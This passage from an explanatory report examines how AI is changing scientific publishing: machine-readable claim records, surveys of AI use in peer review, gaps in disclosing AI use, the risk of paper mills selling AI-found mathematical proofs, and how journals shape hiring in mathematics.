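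OpenEval can also help readers find related work. For example, two *eLife* papers studied, in different brain circuits, how certain connections between neurons weaken. One found that the weakening can happen with or without a particular receptor, depending on the connection, and the other found that it needs the receptor. Neither cites the other, but together they suggest that the mechanism varies between circuits.

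*Claim Graphs for eLife Neuroscience Papers* (Mainen, 2026) breaks ten papers down in more detail, into graphs containing 173 claims. Each claim links to a figure, to the data and script behind it, and to the other claims it depends on. By March, Mainen had verified about 28 of the claims and had not yet tried to verify most of the others.

Even so, the exercise exposed problems that the papers did not mention. One described its analysis plan as preregistered, but the dates showed that the authors had filed it only after preparing the manuscript. In another, the authors chose brain regions because they showed an effect, then tested for the effect in the same regions with the same data. A careful referee might have noticed either problem, but writing down what each claim depends on makes such problems harder to miss. Mainen was the only person to do the readings, with help from AI, so it is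 unclear whether another analyst would produce the same graph.

### Paper on demand and linked records

In 2023 Michael Eisen, a former editor-in-chief of *eLife*, suggested replacing the fixed text with a "paper on demand". Readers would query the experiments, data and analyses directly and get an account suited to their question and expertise. According to Requarth, Eisen expected scientists to "stop using single narratives as the interface between people and the results".

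In the dental example, the manager of another clinic could ask whether texts help patients over 70, even if the paper never mentioned them. But the study might include only 30 such patients. If enough readers ask about enough groups, some will get a striking answer by chance. Researchers writing a fixed paper can search for such results too, but its readers all see the same few analyses and can criticise them.

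The physicist Francesca Colaiori proposes breaking papers up into "knowledge objects", each a single claim, dataset, method or open question. Researchers would publish these objects and link them together, much as people edit a wiki.

AI scientists could instead keep two linked records, one for machines and one for people. The record for people would be ordinary prose, with each claim linked to the matching entry in the machine record. The idea of a machine record predates language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam stored existing knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in logic, chose and ran its own experiments, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King expects future AI scientists to need formal records too, with a complete history of where each result came from. An essay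 in The Transmitter proposes something similar for human scientists, who would check a machine-readable summary and publish it beside their paper.

Two records of the same work can contradict each other, as the written and Lean versions of a proof sometimes do. Proposals for new formats differ on which record should then count. Liu and colleagues treat the structured record as the original, while Lu and Qi choose the manuscript. Yu and Wang trust the PDF on numbers but their own file on how the claims fit together. The manuscript is the sensible choice for a journal because it is what the referees read. For an AI scientist, the machine record is probably better because it is closer to what the system did. If a model writes one record from the other, a match between them doesn't show that either is right.

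### Adoption and earlier attempts

*eLife* has shown the clearest outside interest in these ideas. Its *Exploring AI's potential for improving research engagement* describes work with Pachter's group and Mainen, as well as a small pilot with the company QED Science. In the pilot, software matched comments from human referees to the claims they concerned, and the referees judged about 80% of the matches accurate. This is one of the few tests in which people judged the result. *eLife* is also exploring three other standards, so it has not settled on a format.

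Yu and Wang report that the Knows website has indexed more than ten thousand publications, and call this independent evidence that the format is ready for use. This is weak evidence, because software can generate a file for any PDF without its authors' involvement. The number of authors who write and maintain files for their own papers would be a better measure of adoption. The quality of generated files also depends heavily on the model. An agent answered 88.6% of questions correctly using files by Anthropic's Claude Opus, compared with 72.9% using the best files by the cheaper Claude Haiku. On one very long engineering book, it scored 80% with Opus and zero with Haiku.

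Earlier attempts to change the article stayed small. A nanopublication, a format from around 2010, contains a single claim that software can read, such as a link between a gene and a disease, and a record of its source. *Nanopublication-based semantic publishing and reviewing* describes a field study that used the format for peer review as well as publishing. Yu and Wang say that nanopublications never spread beyond specialist communities because writing them took too much work.

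Executable papers, for which the publisher Elsevier held a competition in 2011, let readers rerun an analysis from inside the article. They need well-packaged code and software that keeps working for years. *Distill*, a machine-learning journal founded in 2017, published articles with interactive diagrams. Its volunteer editors suspended it in 2021, citing burnout and doubts about whether authors needed a journal to publish such work.

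Liu and colleagues argue that earlier schemes for recording failed research struggled because the documentation was extra work that nobody rewarded. AI can now do much of that work, but it doesn't create a reward for it. The schemes may also have struggled because the ordinary article works well. *Rethinking the production and publication of machine-readable expressions of research findings*, which argues for machine-readable results, concedes that the article has survived since 1665 arguably because it is useful for communication between experts.

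### Archiving, effort and citation

Code stops working much sooner than a PDF does. In Mainen's sample, the scripts for three claims no longer ran because a plotting library had renamed one feature. Someone had to make a one-line fix to each. Liu and colleagues admit that most research code goes unmaintained, and hope that agents will repair records as they use them. This may work for popular studies, but an archive would also have to keep the unrepaired version so that readers could see what the authors originally published. Lu and Qi's release file can identify the right version but can't stop the owner from deleting the repository. The safest arrangement is to store a plain document with every record and have a library hold copies of both.

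Automatic record-keeping works only if an AI agent takes part throughout the project. A bench biologist would still have to enter much of the record by hand, and even with a perfect record, readers would need mice or a microscope to repeat the work. Records of failed attempts can also help rivals, so a laboratory planning more experiments has a reason to hide them. Delaying publication would weaken that reason, much as the experiments at CERN release their data years after collecting them.

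Citation is an easier problem to solve. Knows gives every statement its own address and links each version of the file to the previous one, so an author could cite a single claim more precisely than with a page number. The protocol's releases also stay fixed, but accounts written on demand are as hard to cite as a published agent's answers. Making claims separately citable could also encourage authors to count each one as a publication, which would worsen the practice of splitting studies into thin papers.

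### Losing the argument

Requarth's main worry is that scientists would lose the chance to work out what their results mean by writing about them. Someone drafting the dental paper might realise, while writing a paragraph on forgetful patients, that the 20 patients with wrong numbers could change the result. If software turns the files straight into claims, nobody has to write that paragraph, and the problem might go unnoticed.

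Most of the new formats keep a manuscript, which partly answers the objection. Filling in a structured record can also make authors think, particularly if they have to say what result would refute each claim. But authors learn little if an AI fills in the record or writes the paper for them.

Agent-Native Research Artifacts also risk overstating findings, because Liu and colleagues deliberately remove hedges and connecting phrases to save space. "Texts may work because patients forget" could become "texts work because patients forget", though keeping "may" would take up almost no space. Their format instead labels who made a judgement, but readers can't tell from a name how sure that person was.

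Scientists had similar worries about the paper when it was replacing the book. As Requarth recalls, Charles Darwin doubted that the theory of evolution could be presented scientifically in a journal article, which had no room for the facts. A short account appeared in a journal in 1858 and attracted little notice. Darwin set out the full argument a year later in a book, *On the Origin of Species*.

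## What researchers say in interviews and surveys: credit, careers and trust

Most mathematicians find new papers on arXiv, yet they still send their own to journals and often wait a year or more for an answer. Interviews suggest they do this mainly for their careers. Surveys since 2025 have covered how researchers use AI to write and referee papers, but their answers do not always match what they do.

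### Interviews with mathematics editors

*Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on interviews with 87 mathematicians who had edited journals and eight members of publishers' staff. Greiffenhagen also collected 120 short opinions on papers, 100 full referee reports and 50 emails. The sample leans towards people who have done well under the present system. Most of the editors were senior, and 63% of the 111 journals they discussed were in the top quarter of a ranking, partly because editors of good journals were more willing to reply.

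Greiffenhagen asked editors what journals are for today. Many immediately said that they no longer read journals and use arXiv instead. The most common answer was that publishing in them helps people's careers. One editor said that "the primary function of a journal is to rate a paper". Another remembered a strong feeling in arXiv's early days that "the whole system would change completely", but said that it had not.

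Experts often rate a paper's importance very quickly. Since the early 2000s, top mathematics journals have split refereeing into two stages. An editor first asks a senior expert whether the result, if correct, is important enough for the journal. One editor expected this to take one to five minutes. Only papers that pass go to a referee, often a younger mathematician, who may spend days or weeks checking the proof. The experts usually express importance by naming journals, for example writing that a paper is good enough for one journal but not another.

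A hiring committee that counts papers in top journals is therefore relying heavily on a senior mathematician's brief judgement. AI could shorten the second stage considerably, but it is much less reliable at the first. Experts already receive more requests for quick opinions because fast rejections made it "harmless to try" a top journal, and more authors did. One interviewee received three such requests during the one-hour interview. More AI-written papers would mean more requests for the same few experts.

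Greiffenhagen thinks journals survived the web because publications came to matter more for careers. University administrators and assessors from other disciplines can count articles in top journals without understanding them.

### Surveys on AI in writing and refereeing

Publishers have run several of the larger surveys. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, asked 30,570 recent authors and referees for *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) and received 348 responses. Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers, according to Labmate Online's *Frontiers whitepaper finds that artificial intelligence has become embedded in peer review*. Springer Nature ran two surveys with different partners. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl describe one in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (2026), and the other is described in a press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first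 discovery in research workflows* (2026).

| Survey | Date | Responses | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontiers | May and June 2025 | 1,645 | Over half had used AI in refereeing |
| IOP Publishing | August 2025 | 348 | 32% had used AI in refereeing |
| Springer Nature and TBI Communications | 2025 | 1,017 | 69% used AI in research or publishing |
| Springer Nature and Fudan University | March 2026 | 10,480 | Nearly 50% often used AI to gather information and edit |

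IOP Publishing's survey had a response rate of 1.1%, so the finding that 32% of respondents (about 111 people) said they had used AI is almost useless as an estimate for all its referees. The true share of people on the mailing list who had used AI is surely somewhere between 0.4%, if nobody else had, and 99%, if everybody else had, but the survey results can't narrow that range.

A survey with more respondents in China would also report a higher overall rate of AI use in refereeing, even if nobody's habits were different. In the Frontiers survey, 77% of researchers in China had used AI for refereeing, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026).

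In the IOP survey, 57% of respondents would be unhappy if a referee used AI to write a report on their paper, and 42% would be unhappy if a referee used it to improve one. IOP Publishing suggests that researchers may be more comfortable using AI on other people's work than having it used on theirs. That may be true, but these figures don't establish it, because the 32% who had used AI to review and the 57% who objected could be entirely different people. Also, the most common use was to improve the wording of a review the referee had already written, which few journals would object to if the referee disclosed it.

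Tests of AI referees in 2026 showed that AI can analyse a paper's methods, as some respondents had thought. The publisher had also treated this belief as a misconception, so rules based on its view of the technology would already be out of date.

Trivedi and colleagues asked what would make a journal credible. Indexing in major databases came out well ahead, at 58%, while only 29% chose human oversight of refereeing. Indexing helps readers find papers, but some universities also count only papers in indexed journals when they assess researchers, so the answers fit what Greiffenhagen's editors said about careers. Springer Nature has a commercial interest in the survey, which it uses to support a new journal of AI-assisted research.

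### Where answers and behaviour conflict

In the survey that Trivedi and colleagues describe, 39% of researchers said they always disclose their use of AI, and a third said they never had. But Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed the use of AI writing tools. About 70% of the journals had clear rules on the subject.

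Innocent causes may explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it. Most of the papers are older than the survey, and the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025. Some authors may have disclosed their use on a submission form that readers never see. According to Physics World, what appears to be the same study found no significant difference in AI use between journals with and without disclosure rules.

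Nearly half of the journal authors in an Oxford University Press survey admitted that they did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). Mathematicians may now be more open about their AI use, judging by the acknowledgements in Gehrunger's recent arXiv sample.

Usage records don't depend on people's memory or their willingness to admit what they did. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that more than a quarter of the scientists used AI to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid.

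These scientists had all signed up for a free research plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. Software sorted the messages to protect privacy, so nobody could check by hand whether a manuscript belonged to a stranger or to the scientist's own student. The people who wrote the study work for OpenAI as employees or contractors.

### Goldman's case against journals

Goldman thinks designation is the only job journals still do in mathematics, and argues that it can't justify keeping them. Mathematicians were unhappy with publications as a measure of quality before AI, and AI has made that measure worse. Goldman also objects to the cost. French public research spent about €78 million on journal subscriptions, by one survey's estimate. Goldman calculates that this would buy every researcher in France a basic subscription to a leading AI model, with €20 million left over.

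The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed would dispute the claim that journals do nothing else. In a companion paper, *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), they accept that refereeing can't guarantee correctness but much prefer it to preprints alone, because it "adds a bit of certainty". One editor called a refereed paper "orders of magnitude better" than a preprint in this respect. Some also said that mathematicians outside a specialty learn from top journals which of its results deserve attention.

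However, the interviews took place before AI was good at finding errors. Authors can now get much of that extra certainty from a model before they submit, so Goldman's account of validation may be more accurate today than it would have been in 2023.

Replacing the measure is the harder problem. Goldman has "no clue" how mathematicians should evaluate one another instead. If journals closed next year, committees would still have hundreds of applications to compare, and would probably give more weight to recommendation letters and the names of universities, which would hurt good mathematicians without famous supervisors. Journals can therefore be a bad measure and still be better than the likely alternative, though one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees worried that quick opinions at journals also favour authors from prestigious places.

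Goldman also credits journals with giving academics recognition. Academics have great freedom but get very little feedback, especially when they do something well, and an acceptance letter is one of the few ways they hear that they have. Goldman thinks the lack of such recognition may contribute to poor mental health among mathematicians, but does not consider this enough to save the journals. An AI referee could replace the comments on a paper more easily than the recognition, which means something partly because busy colleagues chose to give it.

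In *A living scientific record*, Gubinelli (2026) proposes permanently linking results to later reviews, comparisons and explanations, and keeping journals as one of several ways to select and consolidate results. This compromise answers Goldman's complaint that journals do too little, and it still leaves editors a useful role.

These essays appeared on the blog Proofs and Prompts, whose contributors chose to write about the subject. They are good sources of arguments and can describe incentives in detail, but they don't show how many mathematicians agree. Hagen (2026) invites public answers on the blog in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, but these wouldn't settle the question either. Hagen warns that the questionnaire "definitely won't be" a rigorous survey, and mathematicians who are indifferent or too busy with their own submissions are the least likely to fill it in.

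### Paper mills that sell correct proofs

Ordinary paper mills sell authorship of fake research. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes how a mill could sell authorship of real research. The mill would train one AI system to recognise important open questions and produce them in bulk, and have other systems try to solve them. Even if they solved only a small percentage, the mill could check those proofs by formalising them, write them up and sell the authorship to mathematicians.

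Dolores-Cuenca, a postdoctoral researcher at Yonsei University, asked experts at two events whether this could happen, hoping to hear that it couldn't. Some thought it plausible within a few years and couldn't think how journals would detect it. OpenAI's October release suggests that it may be possible sooner. Many of the problems in it were well known and difficult, yet the computing for each probably cost no more than about $11,000, including failures. Easier problems should cost much less.

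Refereeing wouldn't catch the buyer, because referees judge the proof, and the proof is correct. Journals don't check whether authors bought their papers or even understand them. A detector of AI writing wouldn't help, because the buyer could rewrite the text.

Publication counts are informative only because producing a good paper normally takes ability. Suppose one mathematician writes three good papers a year and another writes one and buys two. A committee sees three papers from each. Every theorem is true and the journals have nothing to retract, but the count now partly measures who was willing to pay. Better validation would make this problem worse, because a proof checked in Lean would make the purchased papers more convincing.

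theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Giovanni Mongardi's point, made in a reader's comment, that buying a finished paper and learning its contents can't be distinguished from giving a known question to a model, understanding its answer and writing it up. In both cases the named author understands a result that someone or something else found. Everyone considers buying the paper unacceptable, but some mathematicians accept using a model this way.

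Another reader suggested requiring a formal proof and a video. A committee could also question candidates about their papers. That would expose buyers who had learned nothing, but Dolores-Cuenca notes that honest speakers may perform badly because they are nervous, new to the topic or using a second language. A buyer who had studied the paper carefully could also pass. That might not matter to a university that wants a good teacher of the subject, but it should matter to one that wants someone who will find new results.

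### Crediting only what AI could not reproduce

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving authors no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if they did that part by hand. Authors would still get credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the mathematics. Guo would apply the same baseline to every paper, so nobody would have to prove who had used AI.

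This would make bought proofs less valuable and reward work that people still need to do. But a committee would struggle to apply it. If 50 applicants each had ten papers, the committee would have 500 results to test. At $100 to $1,000 an attempt, the range estimated for OpenAI's successes, the computing alone would cost $50,000 to $500,000.

The answers would also be unreliable. The paper may already be in the model's training data, so a successful reproduction could come from memory. A failure might mean only that the committee wrote a poor prompt. The committee would also have to decide whether to judge a 2023 proof by the tools of 2023, which it may no longer be able to run, or by today's. If it used today's, a student who had spent a year on a proof could lose the credit whenever a company released a better model.

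Choosing the problem isn't clearly a human contribution either. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI to propose research questions, and Dolores-Cuenca's imagined mill would sell questions along with their answers. A committee usually can't tell from a paper who thought of the question.

Guo's rule is more practical as a guide for reading and interviewing than as a calculation. With five people shortlisted, a committee could read two papers by each and ask why the problem mattered, which attempts failed and which idea led to the result. Guo also wants authors to disclose what they used AI for, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof. This would help the committee choose its questions, but the evidence on disclosure suggests that it shouldn't rely on the answers.

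### Whether hiring and assessment have changed

Declarations against judging researchers by the journals they publish in predate ChatGPT. Goldman cites a 2014 statement from the International Mathematical Union, the assessment principles of CNRS and the San Francisco declaration (DORA), and says that hiring committees still rely heavily on journal publications. Cook and Reuter, who run an evolutionary biology journal, likewise write in *Peer Review Week at JEB* (2026) that "publish or perish" persists although many institutions have "at least nominally" signed up to DORA. These are informed opinions from people close to the system, not measurements of what committees do.

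The interviews suggest one reason the declarations may have had little effect. Mathematicians strongly criticise the impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, but the editors told Greiffenhagen that everyone already knows which journals are best. A committee can therefore give up impact factors, as reformers ask, and still rank candidates by where they published.

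There is little sign that AI has changed this yet. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, urged hiring committees to rewrite their job advertisements for the current season and to reward work that will remain valuable as AI improves. Harlev could point to changes only at publishing venues. ICLR and the journal TMLR have set submission quotas, and TMLR now puts more emphasis on clear writing. These rules may reduce referees' workload, but they barely change a job candidate's reasons for publishing.

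In *Let's stop writing papers…*, Morris (2026), a postdoctoral researcher in Barcelona, would like mathematicians to spend more time explaining and organising what they know. But a publication list will remain the biggest influence on whether Morris gets grants and a permanent job in the next few years, and the number of papers would affect Morris's pay after tenure at the same university. Morris therefore plans to finish a pile of papers, partly for the sake of younger co-authors. In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026) argues that mathematicians blame AI companies for a conflict that mathematicians themselves created by praising understanding while rewarding something else.

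Individuals can't easily resolve that conflict. Harlev used AI to solve an open problem about queues, then spent three weeks with an adviser making the proof clearer. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that someone else would publish first. If committees mainly reward whoever publishes first, an author who takes time to make a proof clearer runs that risk for very little credit, and a rival who posts the model's first correct proof is more likely to be rewarded.
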